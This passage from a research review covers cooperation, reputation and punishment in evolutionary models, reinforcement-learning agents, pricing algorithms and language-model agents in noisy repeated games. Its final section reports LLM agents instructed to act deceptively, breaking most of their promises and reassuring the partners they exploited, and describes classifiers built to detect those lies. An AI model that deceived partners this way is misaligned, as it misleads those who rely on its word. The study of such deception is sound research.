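The problem extends beyond this one rule. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight rules, known as the leading eight, that sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions. They include simple standing and stern judging, and the other six also depend on the potential helper's own reputation. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* that most of the eight become unstable when onlookers sometimes misperceive events. Even when one of them did evolve, cooperation could drop considerably if errors were common.

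In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion about simple standing. They examined all 16 rules that depend only on the helper's action and the asker's reputation. They called a rule evolutionarily stable if a few agents using any of the other 15 would earn less than the majority. The table shows how often agents help when they all use the same rule and onlookers assign the wrong label 2 percent of the time.

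| Rule | Cooperation | Evolutionarily stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | About 96% | Yes, over a wide range of benefits and costs |
| Stern judging | 50% | Never |
| Image scoring | 50% | Never |
| Shunning | About 2% | Only in a narrow range |

The only other stable rule was to consider everyone bad, which means never helping.

Under simple standing, most onlookers still think well of most agents that use the rule and badly of agents that never help, whereas under stern judging both groups get good labels half the time. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the conflict with Hilbe's result to the different tests the studies used. They asked whether a small group of newcomers could do better in a very large population, while Hilbe and colleagues studied populations in which chance also affects which rules take over.

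But their result doesn't cover C's situation, because every agent in their model sees every event. Opinions differ only because onlookers sometimes misjudge what they see.

### Keeping an old reputation or letting it fade

What onlookers do when they see nothing also matters. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compared two possibilities, assuming that all agents share the same opinions.

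In one model, an agent keeps its old reputation whenever nobody sees what it does. Missing information then changes neither the level of cooperation nor the conditions for stability. Suppose onlookers see one action in four. An agent that refuses to help is less likely to lose its good reputation, but a reputation now lasts four rounds on average instead of one. With b = 3, a good reputation is therefore worth 12 instead of 3, so a one-in-four chance of losing it is still an expected loss of 3. An agent that expects to leave soon may lose less, so the result requires agents to stay in the group for a long time.

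In the other model, which Nakamura and Masuda (2011) introduced in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, reputations sometimes fade to "unknown". Let f be the chance that an agent's reputation is known when it asks for help. Full cooperation requires agents to help those with unknown reputations, but a refuser then gets help whenever nobody recognises it. A refusal costs it only fb on average, so cooperation is stable only if

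fb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, others must know an agent's reputation more than a third of the time.

If a server stores reputations, its designer can choose whether to keep an agent's last known label or delete it after a period without news. Keeping it works better, but only when agents share opinions. Kim and Murase note that if each agent keeps its own labels, seeing fewer events makes their opinions less alike and cooperation less stable.

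### When costly punishment helps

Kim and Murase also let agents pay an amount α to take an amount β from an agent with a bad reputation, instead of merely refusing to help it. When reputations fade, the condition for stable cooperation becomes

f(b + β) > c and f(b + β) > α.

With α = 0.5 and β = 4, others need to know an agent's reputation only about 14 percent of the time, instead of 33 percent. This greater deterrence has almost no downside, because agents rarely refuse to help and so are rarely punished. Agents with unknown reputations still receive help, which Kim and Murase compare to "innocent until proven guilty".

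Punishment also helps when onlookers sometimes mistake a refusal for help. It does not help when they assign labels wrongly or when intended help fails, because agents that meant to cooperate then get punished regularly. If such errors are common, everyone can end up worse off than if nobody ever helped.

Agents should treat a missed request like failed help. With s = 0.9 and shared opinions, about 9 percent of willing agents have a bad reputation at any time. Punishing them at the rates above would lower the average payoff from about 1.6 per round to 1.2. It would also be unnecessary, because simple standing and stern judging already sustain cooperation at this error rate if the benefit is more than 1.11 times the cost, according to a formula that Kim and Murase take from *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Where missed requests are the main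 source of error, agents should therefore respond to a bad reputation only by withholding help.

### Making opinions agree

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) attributes the conflicting results on private opinions to differences in how closely agents' opinions match. It proves that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if those opinions are statistically independent. Suppose A considers B bad and is deciding whether to refuse to help B while C watches. If A's opinion of B gives no information about C's, A can't tell whether C will see the refusal as justified. A then does best to help either everyone or nobody, depending on how much its reputation is worth.

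Gossip can make opinions more alike. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe adopt, each action has one onlooker on average, and agents then copy some of one another's opinions. The next table applies their equations to stern judging with a 2 percent error rate.

| Disagreements that gossip removes | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 18% | 60% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 98% |

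With b = 3 and c = 1, stern judging becomes stable once gossip removes just under 18 percent of disagreements. Getting close to full cooperation takes far more gossip.

But copying an opinion doesn't make it correct. If D copies C's opinion of B, B now has a bad reputation with both of them for a refusal that D knew was justified. It would be better for D to tell C what A had done, so that C could judge B again. Murase and Hilbe add that exchanging opinions may use resources, which could discourage agents from doing it.

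Onlookers can also reduce disagreement by judging more tolerantly, as in simple standing, where they approve of all help. Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, simulated 171 strategies in groups of 100 agents and found that some led to high agreement even though everyone judged privately. One strategy they describe, called staying, leaves an agent's reputation unchanged after it deals with someone the onlooker considers bad. D would then keep its good opinion of B without deciding whether the refusal was right. More agreement did not always mean more cooperation, since onlookers can also agree that an agent is bad.

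The problem with tolerance is that an agent may do better by helping everyone. Under simple standing with rare errors, when A considers B bad, a given onlooker agrees only about half the time. Refusing B saves A c but has a 50 percent chance of damaging A's reputation, for an average loss of b/2. Accordingly, Murase and Hilbe find that simple standing is stable only if b is less than about 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, A would gain by helping B anyway. (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found a wider stable range because agents using the most lenient rival strategies in their model also sometimes misjudged others and refused them.) If every agent reasoned this way, constant refusers could exploit them all. Earlier studies suggest that a mixture of simple standing and unconditional helping can resist constant refusers, but Murase and Hilbe caution that it may not resist other strategies.

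With a graded score, C could respond to one refusal by lowering B's score slightly and giving B a little less help, instead of relabelling B as bad. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that, with such scores, missing observations mainly affect how quickly reputations settle. But if scores respond too weakly to behaviour, or help responds too weakly to scores, an agent that refuses loses too little help later, and cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that studies of this kind test only small changes in strategy, so they don't show that a cooperative group could withstand the sudden arrival of agents that never help.

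### Sampling a partner's past

Instead of using labels, A can look at part of B's record. In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), agents meet new partners at random, and each sees k randomly chosen actions from its partner's past. A few agents follow fixed habits whatever they see. Their presence undermines the threat, described in the last section, that one refusal will eventually spread through the whole group. If some agents refuse out of habit, everyone expects refusals to be spreading already and has no reason to keep helping.

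Heller and Mohlin propose a simple alternative for samples of two or more. An agent helps if the sample contains no refusals and refuses if it contains at least two. If there is exactly one, it refuses with a small probability, which in the helping game is c/(kb), or one in six for b = 3, c = 1 and k = 2. Each refusal appears in the samples of k later partners on average, so the refuser loses k × c/(kb) × b = c, which is what it saved by refusing.

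As with belief-free strategies, this balance makes cooperation an equilibrium but not an evolutionarily stable one. The helping game is a borderline case in Heller and Mohlin's analysis because refusing saves the same amount whether or not the partner helps. The same strategy is stable in games where refusing gains more against a partner that also refuses.

The strategy also assumes that errors are rare. With s = 0.9 and k = 2, cooperation survives, but silences rise from 10 to about 17 percent of requests because willing agents sometimes refuse one another. If agents sample three or more actions and still refuse after seeing two silences, cooperation collapses completely. Even an agent that never refuses will have at least two silences among ten requests 26 percent of the time, so A has to raise the cut-off as the sample grows.

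What the record contains can matter more than its length. Heller and Mohlin consider three kinds of record that show more than B's own actions:

- If the record shows only whether both agents helped, as when each complains about the other and nobody can check, cooperation requires b > 2c. Every refusal then counts against two agents and leads to at least 2c/b further refusals on average. If that number is above one, refusals multiply.
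- If the record shows what both agents did, cooperation still requires b > 2c.
- If the record shows what B did only when the other agent helped, cooperation is possible whenever b > c.

The last kind of record works best because it leaves out refusals to help agents that were also refusing. B can then withhold help from an uncooperative partner without harming its own reputation. The agents in the model act at the same time, but a designer could apply the idea to A and B by leaving B's response to A's silence out of the record. C would then have no reason to think worse of B.

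### Learning which rule to use

A designer may not know which assessment rule suits a group. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, trained a central learning agent to choose one for a simulated population of 100. Each member always helped, never helped, or helped only those with good reputations, and members tended to copy more successful strategies. The learner could change the rule at every step, and its reward was the population's level of cooperation. It observed only a sample of between one and 1,000 interactions, not the members' strategies.

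Larger samples of interactions generally led to more cooperation, though not every increase in size helped. A learner that saw one interaction at a time used the same rule in very different populations and could sustain cooperation from only a narrow range of starting points. One that saw 1,000 at a time matched the rule more closely to the population and succeeded from a wider range. However, larger samples made the learning problem harder.

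These results are preliminary, and the conditions were favourable. Recipients gained ten times what helpers gave up, error rates were 1 percent, and all members shared the same opinions. Only the learner had incomplete information, so the experiment did not test the kind of disagreement that divides C and D. Even under these conditions, larger samples brought no improvement in populations made up mostly of agents that always helped and agents that never did. Hardly anyone in those populations acted on reputations, so it made little difference how the learner assigned them.

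## Reinforcement-learning agents that punish and forgive

In the games described so far, an agent helps or refuses in a single move. Real tasks take many steps. If A asks B to repair a failing job, B has to open files, run tests and edit code, and it can withhold effort at any point. Researchers usually study this kind of cooperation with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its policy to earn more reward.

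A common test is the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Cooperating means following a policy of collecting only one's own colour, and defecting means following a policy of taking everything, so no single step counts as a refusal.

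None of the studies reviewed here trained agents whose requests for help sometimes went unseen. The closest are an experiment in which agents lose the messages they use to reward each other and a fishing game in which partners can't see each other.

### Tit for tat for whole policies

An agent can't copy its partner's last move unless it knows which moves are cooperative. In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich dealt with this by training two policies in advance. Agents learned a selfish policy by playing against each other for their own rewards. They learned a cooperative policy in the same way, except that each also received its partner's reward.

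*Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes an agent that starts with a cooperative policy and watches its partner. If the partner deviates from this policy, the agent estimates how much the partner gained and adds this to the partner's "debit". Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to a selfish policy for long enough to cancel the partner's gain, and then cooperates again.

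In the helping game, refusing saves B 1 point, so B's debit would be 1. If A then withholds help once, B loses 2.7 points on average, more than it gained by refusing. But an agent that missed a request also saves 1 point, and its behaviour looks the same to A as a refusal. The threshold gives B some leniency, but the method doesn't check whether B saw the request.

### Judging a partner by results

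That method requires the agent to see what its partner does. For games where it can't, Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed consequentialist conditional cooperation, which looks only at the agent's own rewards. Let R_CC be the average reward per step when both agents cooperate, and R_CD the agent's average when it cooperates and its partner defects. The threshold is

T = (1 − a)R_CC + aR_CD,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is. The agent follows the cooperative policy while its average reward so far is above T, and the selfish policy otherwise.

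With b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.9, R_CC is 1.8 and R_CD is −0.9, so T = 1.8 − 2.7a. If B refuses a share x of the requests it sees and A always helps, A's long-run average is 1.8 − 2.7x. A therefore tolerates refusals as long as x is less than a. With a = 0.05, A never punishes B for refusing just under 5 percent of the requests it sees.

A punishes refusals beyond that allowance severely. A loses 3 points each time B refuses to help and saves only 1 point each time it refuses B, so it has to refuse B three times to make up the loss. Those three refusals lose B 9 points, when it saved only 1 by refusing A.

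Early in a relationship, a few missed requests could push the average of a willing pair below T. The practical version of the algorithm therefore computes a separate threshold for each moment of the game:

1. It simulates many games between two cooperators, and as many between a cooperator and a defector.
2. At each step, it finds a low percentile of the cooperators' total rewards so far, such as the tenth, and the average total of a cooperator facing a defector.
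3. It combines these two numbers using the formula for T.
4. If the agent's real total is below the result, it plays selfishly for that step. Otherwise it cooperates.

With the tenth percentile and a = 0.05, A's threshold after ten rounds of the helping game is about 12.9 points, compared with an average of 18 for two willing agents. A will typically have about 15 points and keep helping if B has missed two requests, but will typically have about 12 and stop if B has missed three.

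Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees. If the partner always follows the cooperative policy, both agents eventually earn the full cooperative average. If the partner's policy keeps the agent's average below T, the partner earns no more than it would if both played selfishly. The proof assumes that long-run averages don't depend on how the game started, and that occasional selfishness toward a cooperator doesn't lower an agent's own reward.

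Neither guarantee covers two agents that both use the rule. In the helping game, A restores its average by refusing B, which lowers B's average. If both fall below the threshold, both refuse and earn nothing, so neither average can recover. A partner can end a punishment early by giving the punishing agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". But an agent that missed a request doesn't know it has anything to apologise for.

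A long good record also makes the rule slow to react. After 1,000 rounds of ordinary cooperation, B could stop helping entirely for about 53 rounds before A's average fell below 1.665, the long-run threshold for a = 0.05. This delay protects a willing partner whose inbox fails for 50 rounds, but it would equally protect a partner that had decided to stop helping.

### The fishing game and risky Pong

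Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the rule in a game called Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish appear on each side and swim to the other, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so an agent that leaves a young fish gives up 1 point and can bring its partner 3, the same numbers as in the helping game. When few mature fish arrive, an agent can't tell whether its partner caught them young or few appeared. Unlike an agent that missed a request, though, the partner knows what it did.

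The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents with selfish rewards and 50 pairs with shared rewards, then used the resulting policies to build agents that followed the rule. In games of 1,000 steps, these agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. They also did well with each other, so the possible deadlock between two users of the rule did not cause serious trouble here.

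They also compared the rule with the learned version of tit for tat in a form of the video game Pong. A player who scored gained 1 and the other player lost 2, so the two did best together by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. In a risky version, the other player lost 20, but only one time in ten. The expected loss was still 2, but each agent could judge its partner's behavior much less reliably from its own results.

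| Agent | Points when paired with its own kind | Points against a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Pong** | | | |
| Always cooperates | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Judges by results | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Learned tit for tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| **Risky Pong** | | | |
| Always cooperates | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
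| Judges by results | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Learned tit for tat | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, judging by results worked about as well as the learned tit for tat and needed much less computation. In the risky version, defectors could exploit the agent that judged by results, because it lost nothing on most of the points they scored and reacted too late. Its partner did 5.7 points better by defecting than by cooperating. Partners of the learned tit for tat still did better by cooperating, because it judged each action by its expected effect.

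But it did worse with its own kind, losing 3.6 points per game, while two unconditional cooperators lost only 0.7. Unwarranted punishment could explain this, but the researchers didn't trace the cause. They measured conditional punishment, meaning whether agents punished defectors and spared cooperators, but did not follow chains of retaliation.

A's choice between the two methods depends on the evidence it has. Without B's log, A can judge only by results, which takes many rounds. If A can see the log, it can react to a single refusal. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents need to combine both kinds of evidence.

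### When the partner is still learning

A partner that is still learning may behave badly because it hasn't yet found the cooperative policy. In their 2020 draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché use a statistical test to distinguish this from defection. Their agent starts from the hypothesis that its partner is using a cooperative learning method. It estimates what policy such a learner would have by now, then compares how well that policy and an unrestricted one explain the partner's recent actions. If the unrestricted policy fits much better, the agent concludes that its partner is defecting.

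In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noisy rewards, the agent then punished for one episode and went back to cooperating. Two such agents learned to cooperate fully. When the agent was paired with a selfish learner, it punished the learner, and both ended up defecting. The punishment was again conditional, and the agents could see every action. A designer could adapt the test to silences by including missed requests in the hypothesis of innocence. A would then punish only if its partner was silent more often than a willing partner was likely to be.

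In Clifton and Riché's approach, designers also have to agree in advance on what counts as a good joint outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) studies agents whose designers have not agreed. It represents each standard for a good outcome as a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by combining the agents' payoffs. In simple dilemmas such as the Coin Game, different standards lead to the same behaviour. They conflict in what the paper calls asymmetric bargaining problems, where several outcomes benefit both agents but favour them unequally.

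The helping game becomes such a problem if A loses 1 point by helping and B loses 2. Suppose every request gets through. If both always help, A earns 2 per round and B earns 1, which gives the highest total. If A's standard is the highest total, it expects B to help every time. If B's standard is equal payoffs, it will help only 80 percent of the time, which gives each of them 1.4. A then punishes B for refusing one request in five, and B sees itself as punished for behaving fairly.

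Both agents already agree about what happened, so better logs would not end their conflict. The mutual punishment in the example is deduced from the two standards, not observed in an experiment. The paper addresses a failure to agree on what cooperation is, which can look just like a retaliation spiral in the logs.

### Acknowledgement tokens

Phan, Sommer and colleagues, in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a way to reward and penalise each other through messages. Their acknowledgements work more like thanks than like confirmations of receipt. After every step, the agents exchange messages in two phases:

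- **Request:** an agent whose situation has stayed the same or improved sends a token, normally worth 1 point, to each of its neighbours.
- **Response:** each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and checks whether its situation has at least stayed the same. If so, it sends back +1. If not, it sends back −1.

Each agent then learns from an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = original reward + highest token received + lowest response received.

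Suppose two agents in the Coin Game have averaged 0 points so far and judge their situation against that average. If A takes a coin of B's colour, A gains 1 and sends B a token. B has lost 2, which the token doesn't make up for, so B sends back −1, leaving A with an adjusted reward of 0. If A takes a coin of its own colour, B has lost nothing, so the two thank each other and accept each other's thanks, and A's adjusted reward is 3. The exchange gives A a reason to leave B's coins alone even if A doesn't know what B wants.

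Comparing rewards with a past average worked poorly. The agents learned much better when they also estimated whether the step had improved their future prospects. They then learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners ended up defecting. In Coin Games with two and four agents, they cooperated more than agents using the other methods tested.

Phan and colleagues then made each attempt to send or receive a message fail with a probability of 10, 20, 40 or 80 percent. At a 10 percent failure rate, a token arrives 81 percent of the time, and the token and its response both arrive 66 percent of the time. At 80 percent, both arrive less than once in 500 attempts.

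In a Coin Game where four agents could all message each other, cooperation fell even at a 10 percent failure rate. At 80 percent, at least half the coins that agents took were still of their own colour, compared with a quarter if they took coins at random. In a harvesting game with 12 agents, apples stopped growing back if the agents picked too many, and agents exchanged tokens only with others nearby. Failure rates of up to 40 percent had little effect on cooperation in this game, but it dropped sharply at 80 percent.

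These results are encouraging about unreliable channels, but they don't carry over to missed requests. In the token exchange, only an explicit rejection lowers an agent's reward. A lost message removes some of the agents' incentive to cooperate, but nobody is punished for it. In the helping game, by contrast, A loses something when a message disappears and may blame B. The token-exchange agents also keep no record of past rejections, so one rejection can't directly provoke another. The study therefore measured how well agents learn to cooperate when messages fail, not whether lost messages set off retaliation.

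The design's use of explicit rejections may still be useful. An agent that rejects a token tells the sender, so silence does not mean rejection. If agents also had to refuse requests for help explicitly, A would have no reason to treat silence as a refusal.

Phan and colleagues also tested groups in which one agent didn't follow the protocol. It either ignored the exchange entirely, sent no tokens, or disregarded the responses it got. In the four-agent Coin Game, all three behaviors made the group less cooperative, and ignoring the exchange reduced cooperation the most, but the group still did better than ordinary learners. In the harvesting game, one such agent made no noticeable difference.

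The value of a token also matters. In the four-agent Coin Game, only tokens worth 1 point worked well. With larger ones, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move away and collected the coins alone. In the harvesting game, agents with tokens worth 4 points could earn more by thanking each other for doing nothing than by picking apples.

### Agents that learn to punish

The agents described so far followed punishment rules that a designer had written. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) let agents learn for themselves when to punish. Five agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and could punish their partner after each round. The punisher lost 10 points and its target lost 3, but an agent that punished a defector got points back. When it got back 7, for a net loss of 3, agents didn't learn to punish and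 cooperation never developed. When it got back 12, for a net gain of 2, they learned to punish and to cooperate.

For roughly the first 140 of 2,000 episodes, agents that could punish only their own partners often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishing defectors increased their rewards, and cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350. As defectors became rarer, so did punishment. When uninvolved agents did the punishing, the group cooperated more, but it never entirely stopped punishing cooperators and earned less reward overall.

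Later in training, cooperation in groups with only direct punishment rose and fell slightly. Dasgupta and Musolesi interpret this as cycles of defection and punishment, in which agents start to defect when punishment becomes rare. These cycles are not spirals of retaliation, because an agent deciding whether to punish saw only what both players had done in the dilemma, not who had punished whom.

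The rewards also depend on the environment correctly recording who defected. If it recorded every missed request as a defection, agents would earn 2 points each time they punished a willing partner for missing one, and punishment would not fade as cooperation spread. If the environment's record was correct but the agents couldn't tell refusals from missed requests, punishing a silence would gain points on average only if the silence was more than 83 percent likely to be a refusal. With s = 0.9 and r = 0.02, that likelihood is 15 percent, and punishing would lose an average of 8.2 points.

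Rewarding agents for punishing can also fail. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested an earlier method that gives agents artificial rewards for enforcing a group's norms. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. They were punishing to collect the artificial rewards, not to answer each other's punishments, although the result looks like the end of a retaliation spiral.

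Tang and colleagues' own method has no such rewards. Each agent trains a neural network to predict which of its partner's actions would hurt it most, and treats those actions as defections. It fines its partner more for worse ones, and also pays a cost itself. The agent then checks whether its fines are working. It divides the game into periods and sets

probability of punishing = 1 − share of past periods in which punishment did not work.

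Punishment counts as having failed in a period if defections are still common and have not clearly declined. If it failed in six of eight periods, the agent punishes a defection only 25 percent of the time.

Under this rule, A would eventually stop punishing both a willing partner with a broken inbox and a partner that always refuses, because fines can't change either partner's behavior. Stopping makes sense when A also loses something by punishing. But if the punishment is to withhold help, stopping means that A starts helping a constant refuser again.

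In the Coin Game, recognising defections mattered far more than easing off punishment. Two agents using the full method earned a combined 24.63 points, and two that always punished defections earned 24.62. When an untrained network replaced the one trained to recognise defections, the total fell to 0.01. Easing off helped only against partners with fixed behaviour, because it avoided wasted fines. The study measured conditional punishment, in which agents fined only actions they had seen and judged harmful.

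### Pricing algorithms that seem to punish

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has learned to punish. In the best-known case, two simulated firms use software that learns what price to charge. The firms would earn most if both charged high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that the programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and both prices then went back up. The researchers called this a reward-punishment scheme, which in the terms used here would be a short punishment followed by forgiveness.

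Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of such programs and found the same pattern. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and 98 percent of pairs returned to their earlier prices, after 4.7 periods on average.

They then stopped the programs from learning and tested them further. When they forced one firm to raise its price, which benefits its rival, the rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, the programs would return to the same prices from any starting point, so returning to them after a price cut was not evidence of forgiveness. When they paired programs that had not trained together, most of the coordination disappeared, and the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

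The supposed punishment didn't deter undercutting either. A single price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, but the best strategy for departing from the agreed prices raised a firm's profit by an average of 17.5 percent. Prices stayed high because neither program had found that strategy.

The experiment therefore found neither a retaliation spiral nor real conditional punishment. Each program also had access to both firms' exact prices from the previous period, so the results don't show how such programs would behave in Green and Porter's market, where firms can't see what their rivals do.

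These tests are also useful outside pricing. Suppose A has learned its own policy, and when B is silent, A withholds help once and then resumes helping. To find out whether A is punishing B, a designer could check whether A also withholds help after B has been unusually generous, whether it reacts the same way to an unfamiliar partner, and whether B could gain by refusing more often.

### Failing to learn cooperation

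Agents may also stop cooperating because they never gather enough information to learn that cooperation benefits them. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues studied groups of 30 agents that chose their own partners for a prisoner's dilemma. When each agent remembered only how others had last treated it, most interactions ended with one agent exploiting the other. When one randomly chosen agent also watched each game, mutual cooperation rose above 90 percent, and most agents learned tit for tat or unconditional cooperation. In groups of 50, the rate was about 85 percent with one observer and above 90 percent with two.

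Agents with too little information failed to learn to cooperate, but they showed no sign of a retaliation spiral. They kept returning to the same few partners and had trouble when one of those partners changed its behaviour. The observers never misread what they saw, so the experiment didn't test the conflicting reputations that arise when an onlooker sees only part of a quarrel.

Learning agents can also develop habits that make an early refusal uninformative. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), agents knew nothing about a new partner but could leave after any round. They learned to defect in the first round, stay anyway, and then cooperate only with partners that cooperated. The initial defection discourages agents from exploiting one partner after another, because every new relationship starts with a bad round. Among such agents, a new partner that stays silent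 once is only following the custom, so A would learn nothing about its character even if it knew that the silence was a refusal.

Agents can lose forgiveness during training. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) simulated agents that each adjusted two numbers, the chance of cooperating after a partner cooperated and the chance of cooperating after it defected. The second corresponds to the forgiveness probability g. In a starting population where every combination of the two was equally common, learning at first lowered both numbers, whatever strategy an agent began with. When all the agents learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When their speeds varied, some slow learners still forgave after the fast ones had stopped, and the population eventually settled on generous tit for tat. A designer who trains identical copies of one agent may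 therefore get a less forgiving group than one who varies how fast they learn.

### The closest evidence of a retaliation spiral

Mahadew and Shock came closest to measuring a retaliation spiral. Cooperation between their paired intention-inferring agents collapsed as errors became more common, and at an error rate of 15 percent, both agents cooperated in only 25 percent of rounds. At intermediate error rates, results varied widely between the 30 runs, with some pairs still cooperating and others not, as one would expect if a few early accidents can push a pair into lasting retaliation. However, the errors changed actions after an agent had chosen them, so both agents always knew they had a choice to make.

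Their analysis also identifies a drawback of planning ahead. An agent that considers several rounds together excuses an accident only if it believes its partner will stay cooperative throughout. If it puts the chance of cooperation at 85 percent in each round, the chance that cooperation lasts is 52 percent over four rounds and 44 percent over five. An agent planning over five rounds therefore expects its partner to turn hostile at some point, so it retaliates.

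No such collapse occurred when the partner played ordinary tit for tat. Tit for tat is easily provoked, but its rule never changes, so the learning agent could work out how it would respond. If A infers B's motives from B's silences, it may therefore be safer for B to follow a fixed forgiveness rule than to infer A's motives in the same way.

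## Language-model agents in repeated games with errors

Researchers can put a language model into a repeated game without first training it on the game, because its training data already covers the prisoner's dilemma. These agents can also write to each other, so an agent that has failed its partner has a chance to explain.

### GPT-4 after one defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3.

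GPT-4 knew how many rounds there were, and a selfish player should always defect in a game with a known last round, so its refusal to forgive may have been self-interest. But self-interest can't explain why GPT-4 behaved differently after being told about mistakes, since always defecting is still the selfish choice when the other player can make them. If A is a language model, telling it that requests sometimes go missing may change how it treats silence.

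*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) similarly found that GPT players rarely returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, whether their instructions described them as selfish or fair.

### Two agents fall out of step

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) warned their agents about mistakes from the start, then gave every action a 10 percent chance of turning into its opposite. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and its partner got 0. Games lasted 30 rounds, but the agents knew only that each round had a 70 percent chance of being followed by another.

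The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Neutral agents had no special instructions, benevolent agents were told to value their partner's payoff as much as their own, and deceptive agents were told to act selfishly and were free to mislead. Each pairing played 15 games in which the agents could send one sentence per round and 15 in which they could not communicate.

In one game without messages, two neutral agents fell into a retaliation spiral:

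1. They cooperated for the first few rounds.
2. In round 6, one defected on purpose to test its partner, which it described as a "calculated risk".
3. The partner retaliated just as the first agent returned to cooperation. The first agent then answered that retaliation while its partner was returning to cooperation, and so on.
4. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again. Both defected until the end.

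Tit for tat produces this same pattern after a missed request, and here the agents' written reasoning confirms it. However, this is only one game, and it began with a deliberate test rather than an error.

In an example with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept doing so. The researchers interpret the message as attributing the trouble to noise, but the agent doesn't mention a mistake in the sentence they quote. Expressing hope for future cooperation may be all that two agents need to start cooperating again.

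Across all their games, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 percent of the time without messages (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 14 percent) and 22 percent of the time with them (18 to 27 percent). Without messages, the agents' play most resembled harsh versions of tit for tat, including one that retaliates twice for each defection. With messages, it resembled more forgiving versions.

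### What an excuse is worth

Deceptive agents used the same channel to reassure partners they were exploiting. They broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1 percent and benevolent agents none. (These rates must refer to what agents intended, because noise alone would reverse one promised move in ten.)

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured, in bits, how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents removed about half a bit of uncertainty, and messages from deceptive agents removed 0.02 bits. Deceptive agents made promises so routinely that their partners could learn almost nothing from a promise.

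Bayes' rule shows why this matters for forgiveness. Suppose that 10 percent of partners behave like the deceptive agents and the rest like the neutral ones, and that A sees B defect after promising to cooperate. After allowing for noise, deceptive agents appear to break 77 percent of their promises and neutral agents 11 percent. The chance that B is deceptive rises from 10 to about 44 percent.

B explains that the defection was an accident. If deceptive agents offer this excuse as often as neutral ones, A's estimate that B is deceptive should stay at 44 percent. If they offer it only a quarter as often, the estimate should fall to about 16 percent. An excuse should reduce A's suspicion only if deceptive agents use it less often than neutral ones, perhaps because using it puts them at a disadvantage or because A can check it. Otherwise A learns more from B's record, since a second broken promise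 would raise the estimate to about 85 percent.

A can't rely on wording to spot the lies either. Deceptive agents made 1,261 promises to cooperate, and in 25 cases they meant to keep the promise but noise reversed the move. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish these accidents from lies, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used the messages scored 0.65, one that used the agents' private written reasoning scored 0.50, and one that used the model's internal activations scored 1.00. But A would normally have no access to the activations, and 25 accidents is a small sample.

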